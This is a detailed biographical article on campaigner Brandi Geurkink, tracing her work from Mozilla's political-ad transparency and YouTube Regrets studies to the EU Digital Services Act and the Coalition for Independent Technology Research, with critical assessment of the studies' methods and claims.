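# Brandi Geurkink: career from Mozilla advocacy to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research

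## Early career and arrival at Mozilla

Brandi Geurkink is a campaigner in Berlin who works on platform accountability, the effort to hold online platforms responsible for the effects of their design through publicity, outside research or law. Since January 2024 she has been the first executive director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership organisation that defends the right to study technology's effects on society. Before that she worked at Mozilla, the nonprofit group behind the Firefox browser, where she created YouTube Regrets, which collected people's reports of YouTube videos they wished they had not seen.

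Most public information about her career comes from short biographies on the websites of employers, funders and conferences. These biographies are much more informative about her job titles than about dates.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Before Mozilla, years unpublished | Organiser and campaigner, ONE Campaign, Washington, D.C. |
| Before Mozilla, years unpublished | Organiser and campaigner, International Civil Society Centre, Berlin |
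| By mid-2019 | European campaigner, Mozilla Foundation |
| By late 2021 | Senior Manager, Advocacy, Mozilla Foundation |
| 2022 to 2024 | Senior Fellow in policy, Mozilla, with other part-time roles |
| From January 2024 | Executive director, Coalition for Independent Technology Research |

The later dates are reliable. The Mozilla Foundation's page on her fellowship gives 2022 to 2024, and its announcement of the Coalition job gives a start date of January 2024. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Brandi Geurkink*, an undated profile from the fellowship period, lists her part-time roles as a research fellow at the endowment and a strategic consultant to Reset Tech, a philanthropic organisation concerned with media and democracy.

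### Before technology

According to the January 2024 announcement, she had spent nearly ten years as an organiser, campaigner and advocate, so she probably got her first job in the field around 2014. Her time at ONE probably came before the Berlin post, but this is a guess based on the biographies, which seem to list her roles from most recent to earliest.

ONE is an advocacy group of more than seven million people campaigning to end extreme poverty and preventable disease, particularly in Africa, according to *Friederike Röder*, a World Bank profile of a ONE director. The group largely presses governments for money and promises. Its *Annual Report 2015*, for instance, describes its support for the launch of the UN's development goals and its plans to lobby world leaders to refill the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, TB and Malaria. Geurkink's work there is unrecorded beyond her title.

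The International Civil Society Centre is a smaller organization that serves large charities. Peter Eigen and Burkhard Gnärig founded it in Berlin in 2007, according to the Centre's *Our impact*, and Amnesty International, Oxfam International and Transparency International were among its first shareholders. It runs leadership retreats and starts joint projects, some of which it later hands to others.

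One of those projects was the Civic Charter, a statement of people's rights to take part in public life, drawn from laws and conventions that their governments had already accepted. The International Civil Society Centre's *Civic Charter* invites people to sign it and join activists in other countries who help one another when governments violate those rights. The Centre ran the project for three years. In July 2019 it passed the Charter to the federation ActionAid because it had concluded that a group with stronger grassroots connections would serve the activists better, according to the Civic Charter's *Announcement* (2019).

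Geurkink may well have worked on the Charter. An undated invitation to a Charter meeting in Arusha, Tanzania, appears on a mailing list under the Russian heading *Только для членов сети CAN* ("Only for members of the CAN network"). It gives "Brandi", without a surname, as the contact for activists' questions. The name and the subject fit, but this is only a hint.

*Meet Mozilla's Advocacy and Research Team*, a Mozilla Foundation staff page from late 2021, gives a fuller list of her causes: poverty relief, tenants' rights, democratic dissent, money reform and internet freedom. Poverty relief matches ONE's work, and democratic dissent matches the Centre's work on civic rights. None of the sources links her work on tenants' rights or money reform to a named employer. None of these biographies mentions her education, nor do the later speaker profiles from CPDP and re:publica, both titled *Brandi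 Geurkink*.

### A campaigner at a software company's owner

The date Geurkink started at Mozilla is not public. The earliest firm evidence of her work there is two interviews from after the European Parliament elections of May 2019, which both give her title as European campaigner. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, published one as *HATE SPEECH* (2019). In the other, the writer Lauren L. Finch interviewed Geurkink together with Jon Lloyd, then Mozilla's head of European campaigns, for MobilisationLab, a website for campaigners.

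Geurkink told CIVICUS that her job at Mozilla had puzzled her family, who pointed out that she was not a software professional. The confusion is reasonable, because Mozilla is two organisations. The Mozilla Corporation makes the Firefox browser and competes in a market. The Mozilla Foundation is a nonprofit that wholly owns the Corporation and, by Geurkink's account, receives the profits from the browser. It funds fellowships, an annual report about the state of the internet and campaigns to change how technology companies behave. Geurkink worked for the Foundation, campaigning against the practices of big technology companies.

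In the same interview she described a view of platforms that runs through her later work. She argued that disinformation and hate speech are social and political problems that platforms amplify because they earn money from attention. In her view, people who spread extremist material are therefore using the platforms as the designers intended, for a political purpose, rather than abusing them. She applied this to YouTube's recommender system, which chooses the videos each user is shown next, and said that it often led people towards more and more extreme videos. She offered no data for that claim in the interview, and an outsider would have struggled to produce any in 2019.

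She was also wary of "fake news" laws, noting that some governments were using them as an excuse to suppress dissent. She preferred transparency, especially about who pays for political advertising and whom they target. Her first documented campaign at Mozilla was on that subject.

### The political-advertising archives of 2019

Online political advertising is hard for outsiders to monitor. A party can pay Facebook to show an advertisement only to retired homeowners in one district, for example, so a journalist who lives elsewhere will never see it. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. Under the code, the big advertising platforms promised to open archives of the political advertisements they ran in the European Union. Researchers would access the archives through an API, which lets outside programs request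 a platform's data. The companies set their own deadline of spring 2019, just before the European elections in May.

In late January, Facebook blocked tools that let users see how political advertisers were targeting them, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *An inside look at our campaign to hold Google and Facebook accountable*. The news organisation ProPublica, the group Who Targets Me and Mozilla each had one. A few days later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in praise of transparency.

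Mozilla (2019) complained to the European Commission on 31 January, arguing that the archive had to be open to everyone now that Facebook had shut out the alternatives. In February it published a second letter, addressed to Facebook, with about 40 partner organisations and 11,589 individual supporters. Mozilla's *Open Letter* demanded three things by 1 April: a working public API, clear labels showing the sponsor and amount spent on political advertisements, and an end to the harassment of good-faith researchers. Facebook's product director Rob Leathern quickly replied that the company planned to open the API in late March. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook urged to offer an API for political ad transparency research* reproduces the reply.

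Mozilla brought 36 organisations to Paris for two days, where researchers repeatedly warned that the promised archives would probably fall short. So Mozilla worked with ten outside researchers to define what an adequate archive would contain, and published the list in *Facebook and Google* (2019) in late March, as Facebook prepared to launch its API. The list was specific enough to assess the API against, and Mozilla did so a month later in *Facebook’s Ad Archive API is Inadequate* (2019).

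| What the researchers asked for | What Mozilla found in Facebook's API, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| All political and issue advertisements, with no restriction by keyword | Search by keyword only, so nobody could tell whether the archive was complete |
| The content, cost, audience, engagement and targeting criteria of each advertisement | No targeting criteria, and no clicks, likes or shares |
| A unique identifier for each advertisement, bulk downloads, and a day's data in under two hours | No identifiers, no bulk downloads, and limits on the rate of searches |
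| New advertisements within 24 hours and old ones going back ten years | Seven years of storage; too early to judge the rest |
| Public access, with freedom to share the data | Access under Facebook's terms for developers; too early to judge |

Mozilla counted three failures and two open questions, although its own subtitle described the open questions as passes. The technical problems make such an archive hard to use. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much parties spent on advertisements about migration. A keyword search finds only the advertisements that contain the words she thought of. She can run more searches with different words, but without identifiers she cannot reliably tell which results are the same advertisement, so she cannot combine them into a total. Mozilla estimated that studying one region or topic could take months.

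Mozilla had planned a public dashboard of political advertising for the election, but the problems with Facebook's transparency API got worse once staff began using it. Mozilla's *Empowering voters to combat election manipulation* (2019) reported that identical searches returned wildly different results and that staff spent all of April working around the API. They managed to produce some summary reports on spending and views. The API then broke from 18 to 26 May, which included the vote and the last days before it. The trade site Netimperative's *Mozilla exposes 12 major bugs in Facebook’s transparency API* (2019) reported that Mozilla had documented 12 major faults.

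Google's archive also lacked advertisers' targeting criteria, but Mozilla judged in May that it met four of the guidelines and was much better than Facebook's. However, Google released its archive so close to the election that the Mozilla Foundation called it "functionally useless".

Mozilla was hardly a neutral examiner, because it ran the campaign, helped write the criteria and then did the grading. But it was not the only source for the main complaint. The European Commission said in April that Facebook's archive needed further technical improvements, and the New York Times reported on Facebook's failure to fix critical errors eight days before the election, as the Mozilla Foundation noted in 2020. Any researcher with access could also check the factual findings, such as the missing targeting data.

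It is unclear how much of this was Geurkink's own work. She was plainly part of the campaign, since she and Lloyd spoke for it afterwards. But the researchers' guidelines do not list her as an author or signatory, and Mozilla's account of the campaign describes team members by function and names almost none of them. The lessons she and Lloyd drew for Finch are clearer. They had come to see independent researchers as the people directly harmed by the companies' secrecy, and as allies a campaign could organise. They also thought it had helped to define a good archive in advance, because regulators could then compare the real one with that definition. Mozilla's main regret was that it had waited on the companies' repeated promises and published the guidelines too late to change what Facebook built.

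In the CIVICUS interview, Geurkink concluded that the companies that had signed a voluntary code had failed to deliver what they promised and had faced no consequences. She asked whether lawmakers would now start "mandating transparency instead of requesting it". The European Union eventually did so for large platforms in the Digital Services Act of 2022.

### Seeing what other people see

Advertisements at least had an archive, however bad. Recommendations had nothing of the kind, and they pose the same problem in a harder form.

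If two sisters watch the same YouTube video about back pain, YouTube might next offer one of them stretching exercises and the other a man selling a miracle cure, because of something she watched last month. A researcher who opens the same video would get a third list, based on the researcher's own history. The videos are all public, but only YouTube has the full record of which ones it recommended to whom. The researcher could watch every back-pain video on the site and still not know whether the system had recommended the miracle cure to ten people or ten million.

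There are three ways round this, and none is very good. The first is to ask the company for data, usually through an API. This can yield a lot of data cheaply, but the company decides what to include, as the advertising archive showed, and can later withdraw access. In March 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would close CrowdTangle in August. Tens of thousands of journalists, watchdogs and election observers relied on this monitoring tool. The Mozilla Foundation's *Open Letter To Meta* (2024) protested that the closure would come before several national elections.

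The second way is scraping, which means collecting data automatically from web pages, with or without the platform's consent. A scraper can gather public posts and videos in bulk without waiting for anyone to build an interface. Scraping is less useful for studying recommendations, because the platform responds to the scraper as it would to any other visitor. A researcher can set up dummy accounts with invented viewing habits and learn a good deal about how the system reacts to them, but this doesn't show whether real people have the same experience.

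The remaining method is data donation, in which users volunteer records of what a platform showed them, often through a browser extension. Only this method captures the recommendations that reached the sisters. But people who sign up for a study of bad recommendations may well have had bad recommendations, so their experience cannot be assumed to represent everyone's. Platforms can also disrupt the method by interfering with the tools, as Facebook did in January 2019. Geurkink nonetheless used data donation to study YouTube.

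## The YouTube investigation and European law, 2019 to 2022

YouTube Regrets began as a collection of stories. In August 2019 Mozilla wrote to YouTube urging it to work openly with independent researchers. On 10 September Mozilla asked the public for accounts of recommendations that had gone badly wrong, according to its timeline of the campaign, and in October it published 28 of them. One parent reported that a ten-year-old girl had searched for dance videos, found videos promoting extreme dieting, and begun restricting what she ate and drank. Mozilla called the stories "anecdotes, not rigorous data" and said YouTube was partly to blame because it gave researchers no better data.

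In a post for Mozilla that October, after its staff had met with YouTube, Geurkink asked the company to give researchers a large, representative sample of public videos. The data would include how many times YouTube had recommended each video and how many views followed. She also asked for research accounts with simulated viewing histories, and for looser limits on API requests. YouTube had told Mozilla that it was cutting recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Geurkink complained that nobody outside the company could verify this.

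A year later YouTube still had not released the data, so Mozilla started collecting data from users. In September 2020 it launched RegretsReporter, an extension for the Firefox and Chrome browsers. A volunteer who regretted watching a video could click a frowning face and fill in a short form. Ashley Boyd, who ran Mozilla's advocacy work, asked volunteers to use YouTube as they normally would and not to look for bad videos, as reported in The Next Web's *Mozilla needs your help to expose YouTube's recommendation algorithm* (2020).

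Mozilla credits Geurkink on its author page with creating the YouTube Regrets campaign. A larger team carried out the investigation that grew out of it. Fred Wollsén built the extension, and Geurkink wrote the report with Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist, and five contributing authors. Research assistants at the University of Exeter watched the videos. Reset Tech, which Geurkink advised during her later fellowship, funded the work. Geurkink, by then Mozilla's Senior Manager of Advocacy, represented the study in the press. The report does not specify who did the statistics, though McCrosky is the most likely candidate.

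### The July 2021 study

Mozilla published the results in *YouTube Regrets* (2021). Data collection ran from 22 July 2020, when a test group started, to 31 May 2021. In that time, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed the extension. Of these, 1,662 (about 4%) reported at least one video, filing 3,362 reports from 91 countries.

Each report contained the video's title, description, view count and link, and recorded whether the volunteer had reached it through a recommendation, a search or some other route. Volunteers could add a category, a comment and a severity rating. They could also send a "trail" of up to five YouTube pages they had visited in the previous five hours. The extension worked out each volunteer's country from their internet address. It also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Mozilla could then divide the number of regrets by the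 number of videos watched to get a rate, so data from the 96% of volunteers who reported nothing was still useful.

Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, but it also wanted to know how many of the videos were bad by YouTube's own standards. A working group of outside experts spent three months turning YouTube's Community Guidelines into a set of questions, such as whether a video should be on the site and whether YouTube should recommend it. In June 2021, 41 research assistants applied the questions to 1,141 of the reports, about a third. Mozilla estimated from their answers that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended by it. Misinformation, including about Covid-19, made up roughly a third of this group. Violent or graphic videos, hate speech and scams were also common.

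The main comparisons were these. The last column is recalculated from the published rates, because Mozilla rounded some of its own percentages down.

| Comparison | Higher figure | Lower figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets per 10,000 videos watched, by route | 13.9 (recommendations) | 9.6 (searches) | 45% (Mozilla: 40%) |
| Regrets per 10,000 videos watched, by country's main language | 17.5 (not English) | 11.0 (English) | 59% (Mozilla: 60%) |
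| Median views per day | 5,794 (regretted videos) | 3,312 (other videos in the trails) | 75% (Mozilla: 70%) |

Brazil, Germany and France had the highest rates, at more than 20 regrets per 10,000 videos. The pandemic was the subject of 36% of the non-English videos that the assistants thought YouTube should not host or recommend, compared with 14% of the English ones.

### What the 71% measures

Most news stories led with the finding that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos people regretted. We can learn almost nothing from that figure alone, though it sounds damning.

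Imagine that YouTube's recommendations were exactly as good as everything else on the site. They would still produce most of the regrets, because they produce most of the viewing. A YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations drove at least 70% of watch time, a number that Mozilla quoted on the first page of its summary. If regrets struck at random, then, about 70% of them would fall on recommended videos. The study found 71%. (Watch time is not the same as the number of videos watched, and the volunteers may not have been typical, so the match is only approximate.)

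The comparison with searches is much better evidence, because it takes account of how much people watched. Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos and 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for. The difference is real but small in absolute terms, at about one extra regret for every 2,300 recommended videos. It does not prove that the recommender system was at fault, because people who search for a video have a better idea of what they are getting than people who accept a suggestion, even one from a thoughtful friend.

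### Objections and replies

The volunteers were self-selected, the usual weakness of data donation, and Mozilla acknowledged that its findings might not apply to other people. One of its rules probably also pushed the rates up. If a volunteer went 56 days without reporting anything, Mozilla assumed they had lost interest and stopped counting the videos they watched, though some may have had nothing to regret.

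Self-selection is a bigger problem for the comparison between countries. Germans may report more videos than Americans because they see worse ones, or because they are more willing to complain. Mozilla mentioned cultural differences in reporting as a possible explanation, but its headline was still that non-English speakers "are hit the hardest". The objection is weaker for the pandemic figures, because a general willingness to complain would increase reports on every subject.

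Robert Hackett stressed in *Fortune* that the regrets were self-reported, and The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform's own policies, study finds* (2021) reported that YouTube questioned the definition of "regret". Mozilla argued that harm online depends on the person, and that a strict definition would have hidden experiences nobody had thought to list. That is reasonable for a first look at a problem, but it means a video that set off an eating disorder and a video that merely annoyed someone each count as one regret.

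It also makes it easy to overstate the findings. Mozilla (2021) said in its press release that YouTube was recommending disturbing videos that "often violate" its policies. The assistants' estimate of 12.2% hardly amounts to "often", and it includes videos that they thought YouTube could host but should not recommend. By June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos were no longer on YouTube, after gathering a total of 160 million views. Some had broken YouTube's rules, while others were removed for copyright reasons or deleted by the uploader. In nearly 40% of the cases Mozilla analysed, YouTube gave no reason. Geurkink's statement was more careful. She said that YouTube "actively recommends videos that violate its very own policies", which the study supports.

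The most serious limitation is that the extension could not record what YouTube recommended to anyone else, or even the recommendations that the volunteers ignored, so it could not show how often YouTube promoted a harmful video. It also could not test Geurkink's 2019 claim that YouTube often led people towards more and more extreme videos, because a trail of five pages is far too short. The trails fit that claim rather badly, since in 43.3% of the cases with a usable trail, the regretted recommendation was unrelated to what the volunteer had been watching. One volunteer went from an Art Garfunkel song to a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate. That is a fault in the recommendations, but not a gradual descent into extremism. When the extension launched, The Next Web pointed out that a recent study had found that YouTube's system favoured mainstream channels and discouraged radical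 viewing. The Mozilla study gives no strong reason to reject that finding.

YouTube replied to the 2021 report that it had made more than 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations. It had said nearly the same thing, with the same number, when the extension came out ten months earlier. It added that views of borderline videos coming from its recommendations were now "significantly below 1%". This is consistent with Mozilla's finding of 13.9 regrets per 10,000 videos, or 0.14%. The two sides disagreed about whether such a small share was acceptable given how much people watched. Mozilla estimated that YouTube's recommendations accounted for 700 million hours of viewing a day, 1% of which would be seven million hours.

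YouTube also objected that it could not check the study because Mozilla had not shared the full data. The objection was fair, though slightly hypocritical. Mozilla had published its analysis code, and it later released the datasets from this study and its successor. When it did, Geurkink told Mozilla that projects like RegretsReporter cost too much for researchers and journalists on small budgets. She held to her original view that the platforms should provide the data.

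The study supports that conclusion better than it supports her claim, in the press release, that YouTube's algorithm "is designed in a way that harms and misinforms people". Mozilla acknowledged that it could not infer why YouTube had recommended any particular video. But the study did show that outsiders could find recommended videos that YouTube later took down, and that even with 37,000 volunteers they could not establish how common such videos were.

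In October 2021 Geurkink presented the study to an international conference of fact-checkers. Tantuco covered the event in *Non-English-speaking countries suffer most from YouTube's lack of transparency*. The project won a Shorty Impact Award, according to the Siegel Family Endowment. On a Mozilla Foundation staff page in late 2021, Geurkink credited the investigation with leading to policy changes at YouTube. She did not name the changes, so the claim is hard to assess.

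### Do YouTube's controls work?

Many volunteers had felt unable to stop unwanted recommendations, so the next study tested the buttons YouTube provides for doing so. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment using data from 22,722 volunteers. A new version of the extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals or, in a control group, no signal. The researchers then compared how often YouTube went on recommending similar videos. The control group makes this the stronger of the two studies, because it let them measure each button's effect. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. A YouTube spokeswoman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube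 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, answered that the controls deliberately do not block whole topics, since this could create echo chambers. Geurkink was not an author, but Ricks and McCrosky thanked her for her leadership in developing and designing the project and the extension.

Both studies describe YouTube's recommender system as it was years ago, and YouTube may have changed it since. European law now requires YouTube to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has complained to the Belgian regulator that YouTube's design steers users away from that option.

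### What Mozilla wanted from the Digital Services Act

The European Commission published its draft of the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and Mozilla liked most of it. Mozilla (2021) set out its position in May, while lawmakers were considering amendments, and made further requests in the YouTube report in July. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the law in October 2022. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

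| What Mozilla asked for in 2021 | What the law requires of very large platforms |
|---|---|
| Advertising archives that also cover newer forms of paid influence | Public archives with targeting criteria, including posts that users declare as commercial |
| Data access for more than university staff | Access for research organisations and, for public data, other nonprofit researchers |
| Regular assessment of the risks from recommender systems | Yearly risk assessments that cover recommender systems |
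| A way to opt out of personalised recommendations | At least one option that does not use profiling |
| Audits that are more than a box-ticking exercise | Yearly independent audits, which the platform pays for |
| Legal protection for researchers who scrape or build their own tools | No express protection of this kind |

Mozilla did well, but the table overstates its influence. The advertising archives and researchers' right to obtain data were already in the Commission's draft, seven months before the YouTube study came out, and many other groups were lobbying for the same things. The clearest change in Mozilla's direction was the wider definition of a researcher. Mozilla says in *A win for data access* that it advised the policymakers writing the law and pressed them to include civil society researchers.

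It is hard to tell how much of the lobbying Geurkink did herself. Owen Bennett, a contributor to the YouTube report, wrote Mozilla's *Advancing system-level change with ad transparency in the EU DSA* (2021). Geurkink's documented contribution is the investigation and the report's recommendations to lawmakers, which she co-wrote. One of these, a "safe harbour" to protect researchers from legal threats, is the only item in the table that Mozilla clearly did not get.

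### How the data-access article works

Article 40 of the law gives researchers two ways to get a platform's data, both only for studying "systemic risks" in the European Union, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, explains that the researchers need not live in the EU.

The simpler route covers data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts and view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must grant access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. This legal duty to cooperate is the advantage over ordinary scraping. Researchers can work for a nonprofit rather than a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, keep the data secure and ask for no more than the research needs.

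To get data that the public cannot see, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher", which means meeting all the conditions above, belonging to a research organisation and promising to publish the results free of charge. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides who qualifies. For YouTube that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because Google's European business is based in Ireland. The regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out the procedure. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has the final say. The law left the detailed procedure to the European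 Commission, which completed it only in 2025.

The difference matters a great deal for research like Geurkink's. In the case of the two sisters whose back-pain video led one of them to a miracle cure, a researcher could use the public route to find out how many people had watched the miracle-cure video. The researcher would need the vetted route to find out how many times YouTube had recommended it and to what sort of viewer, which is the information Geurkink had asked for in October 2019. A campaigning group like Mozilla might well not qualify for the vetted route on its own, since the law defines a research organisation as one whose main purpose is research or teaching. It could still work with a university, as Mozilla had with Exeter.

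### "Cited in the EU's Digital Services Act"

The Digital Services Act does not mention YouTube Regrets, although the Siegel Family Endowment's profile of Geurkink says the project was "cited in the EU's Digital Services Act".

The citation is in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2020), which Commission staff wrote to accompany the draft law. They wrote that the effects of platforms' systems were hard to study, but that some researchers and civil society groups were trying anyway. A footnote with "a short selection of examples" links to the YouTube Regrets campaign page, alongside another project on YouTube and one on Airbnb.

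The document dates from December 2020, so it cannot have drawn on the 2021 findings. By then Mozilla had published its 28 stories and had only recently launched the extension. The Commission's staff cited YouTube Regrets as an example of how little outsiders could learn without access to the platforms' data, a point Geurkink had been making all along. They wrote that such projects took great effort, sometimes broke the platforms' terms of service and could not provide the continuous monitoring that was needed.

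## Fellowship and the founding of the Coalition, 2022 to 2023

Three weeks after Mozilla published the YouTube study in July 2021, Google emailed Geurkink to warn that it might remove RegretsReporter from the Chrome Web Store for violating its policies. Geurkink (2023) wrote in *Big Tech has a glaring double standard*, an article for the business magazine Fast Company, that the email made her uneasy. She did not say which policy Google meant, and the extension stayed in the store. That August, Facebook took stronger action against a similar tool at New York University (NYU), and the protests that followed led to the founding of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research.

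### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran NYU's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Like YouTube Regrets, the project relied on data donation. It captured the targeting information that Facebook had left out of its 2019 archive.

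Facebook told the researchers in the summer of 2020 that the extension would violate its terms of service. In October, shortly before the US presidential election, it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop. They carried on, and in early August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off the project's access to the platform.

Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, gave the company's reasons. The extension scraped Facebook without permission and evaded the systems that detect scrapers. It collected some data that was not public, and some about users who had not installed it or consented to the collection. Facebook had also offered the researchers its own dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which it considered more comprehensive, but they had declined it. Clark also said that Facebook was acting in line with its privacy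 programme under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The last reason proved wrong within days. Facebook acknowledged that the order did not require the shutdown. Levine (2021) then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the FTC, in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

The complaint about other people's privacy is more serious. Mozilla defended the Ad Observer extension in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. It had reviewed the extension twice and found that it collected advertisements and their targeting details, but no personal posts or information about friends. The researchers said they had taken precautions against collecting users' names, ID numbers and friend lists, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user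 privacy rules*. Mozilla was not a neutral reviewer, since it had encouraged people to install the extension, but anyone could check the code because it was open.

The two accounts may be compatible. An advertisement carries the name of whoever placed it, and the advertiser never agreed to take part in the study. If Facebook meant advertisers when it referred to users, the intrusion was slight, because someone who pays to show strangers a political message can hardly expect anonymity.

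Facebook's staff also argued more generally that even a carefully built outside tool might leak data. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* discusses this argument and replies that the company also considers what research could do to its reputation and finances. That is a good reason to distrust Facebook as the judge of such risks, but it does not remove them. Facebook's offer of data does not settle the matter either, because Facebook chose what went into the dataset.

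Edelson took the dispute to Congress in September, with proposals that Mozilla had helped to develop (Mozilla, 2021). She asked lawmakers to require platforms to disclose details of all their advertising and to let the public search widely seen posts. She also asked for a safe harbour like the one Geurkink and her co-authors had requested from European lawmakers in July. It would cover researchers who handled data responsibly and followed professional standards, but would not entitle them to any data.

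### From a protest letter to an organisation

Edelson's supporters had meanwhile published a letter of protest. So many people signed it that the organisers decided the field needed a permanent body, according to the founding document of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022). A small group met in Washington in October 2021 and soon wrote a manifesto. In November they agreed that convenors would control the money and check anything published in the Coalition's name, while a wider team of organisers would vote on decisions in fortnightly calls. The document lists four convenors: J. Nathan Matias, Rebekah Tromble, Susan Benesch and Alex Abdo.

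They spent most of another year preparing. The founding document cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's observation that the internet makes it easy to gather a crowd and skip the organising that would hold it together. The Coalition launched on 12 October 2022 with just under 50 members, almost all in the United States (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2024). By the time it announced Geurkink's appointment as executive director, it had more than 300 individual members and 50 research groups, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

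In *Manifesto*, Matias, Benesch and colleagues argue that society needs trustworthy independent research to reduce the harms of digital technology, and that such research faces powerful opposition. The founding document accuses companies of forbidding outsiders to collect data, breaking promises to cooperate, and keeping their own researchers' findings from the public. The Coalition promised to defend researchers under attack, lobby for better laws and look for funding from outside the industry.

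It also planned to propose a code of conduct under which research projects, with or without a platform's permission, would be vetted in advance according to the risk they posed to the people in the data. This was a sensible response to the Ad Observatory dispute, because a platform's permission is a poor test of whether a study is ethical.

The Coalition defined independence broadly, as Geurkink explained to Hendrix (2024) in *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition*. Members must work outside the technology industry and declare any conflicts of interest when they apply. Some get data through agreements with platforms, often because they have no other way to get it. Others scrape it or build browser extensions, and risk being sued. Geurkink called this a "big tent" approach. Its purpose was solidarity, meaning that a professor with a Facebook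 data agreement should defend one whom Facebook has banned.

The Coalition's use of "independent" is narrower than it seems. Hendrix, who belonged to the Coalition, asked whether the word ruled out taking the platforms' money. Geurkink's answer covered employment and data, but not money. The omission is surprising because the Coalition complained in its founding document that corporate funding had "captured the focus of thousands of researchers".

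### Geurkink's part in the founding

Geurkink told Hendrix that "we started organizing this Coalition, really, back in 2021", but she also said that a group of US-based researchers had set it up. The founding document supports both statements. It thanks her as one of 14 people who contributed to the first gathering and the organising team. It dates their work from October 2022 to June 2023, but those dates must be a year too late, because the document came out in October 2022. She was not one of the four convenors or the manifesto's ten authors, although J. Bob Alotta, a vice president at Mozilla, was one of the authors.

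According to a Mozilla Foundation announcement, she joined the board in February 2022, eight months before the launch. The announcement describes Tromble and Matias as co-founders but does not use the word for her, so "early organiser" is the safest description. She also wrote a paper for the Coalition, *The Essential Role of Industry-Independent Research in US National AI R&D*, with six of the people who wrote the manifesto.

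### The fellowship

In March 2022, a month after joining the board, Geurkink moved from managing advocacy at Mozilla to a senior fellowship in policy. According to Mozilla's *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected*, she would explore data donation as a method of activism and a way to inform policy.

During the same period, Geurkink was a Siegel Research Fellow, as listed in the Siegel Family Endowment's *Meet Our 2022-2023 Siegel Research Fellows*. According to the endowment's *Siegel Research Fellows*, the fellows are selected by institutions it funds, study questions related to its grants, and take part in its seminars. Mozilla presumably nominated her. She also directed a research team at Reset Tech and advised on its technology portfolio, according to the Mozilla Foundation, which does not say what the team studied. None of her biographies names a publication from either role.

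Her main project at Mozilla was a policy framework called "The lifecycle of community-led governance of AI systems". In YouTube Regrets, volunteers decided which videos to report, while Mozilla and its advisers decided what to ask about them and what to recommend. Geurkink wanted to start new data donation projects that would involve the community throughout, according to Mozilla's *New Fellows Start Work to Fuel Trustworthy AI Movement*. Volunteers might help choose the question at the start and decide at the end what to demand from the company, but Mozilla's descriptions do not give that much detail or specify how much power the community would have.

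She also surveyed data donation projects to see how much each one engaged its community. Mozilla describes the survey in the past tense, so she probably finished it.

The project's most concrete product was a set of recommendations to the German government on enforcing the Digital Services Act, which she drew up in 2022 with civil society groups in Berlin. The recommendations, summarised in Mozilla's *A reflection on 2022* (2022), were that community groups should be able to talk to the national regulator through consultative meetings, tiplines or advisory councils, and that the public should have access to data for its own audits. A parent who noticed that a platform kept recommending extreme diets to children could then tell the regulator directly, instead of having to find a campaigning group with a browser extension.

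Neither a final version of the framework nor the survey seems to be public. Mozilla's fellowship page lists four items from 2023, all articles or media appearances. Mozilla (2023) reviewed its fellows' achievements that September and did not mention the framework. Geurkink may have run out of time when she took the Coalition job, but no source gives a reason.

### Twitter's code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published part of the code for its recommender system. Geurkink responded in WIRED with *Twitter's Open Source Algorithm Is a Red Herring*. Twitter had recently closed the free API that researchers used to study disinformation, public health and elections, and access now cost more than $200,000, according to Mozilla's summary of her argument. She thought the company had released the code to distract people from this.

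She was right that the code was a poor substitute. Twitter's system ranks posts by predicting how users will react to them. It learns to do this from records of past reactions, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains, and the release included neither the trained models nor the records. A researcher studying how far a false rumour about polling stations had spread could use the code to learn roughly how Twitter scores a post. To trace the rumour, she would need data, which Twitter had just put beyond most academics' budgets.

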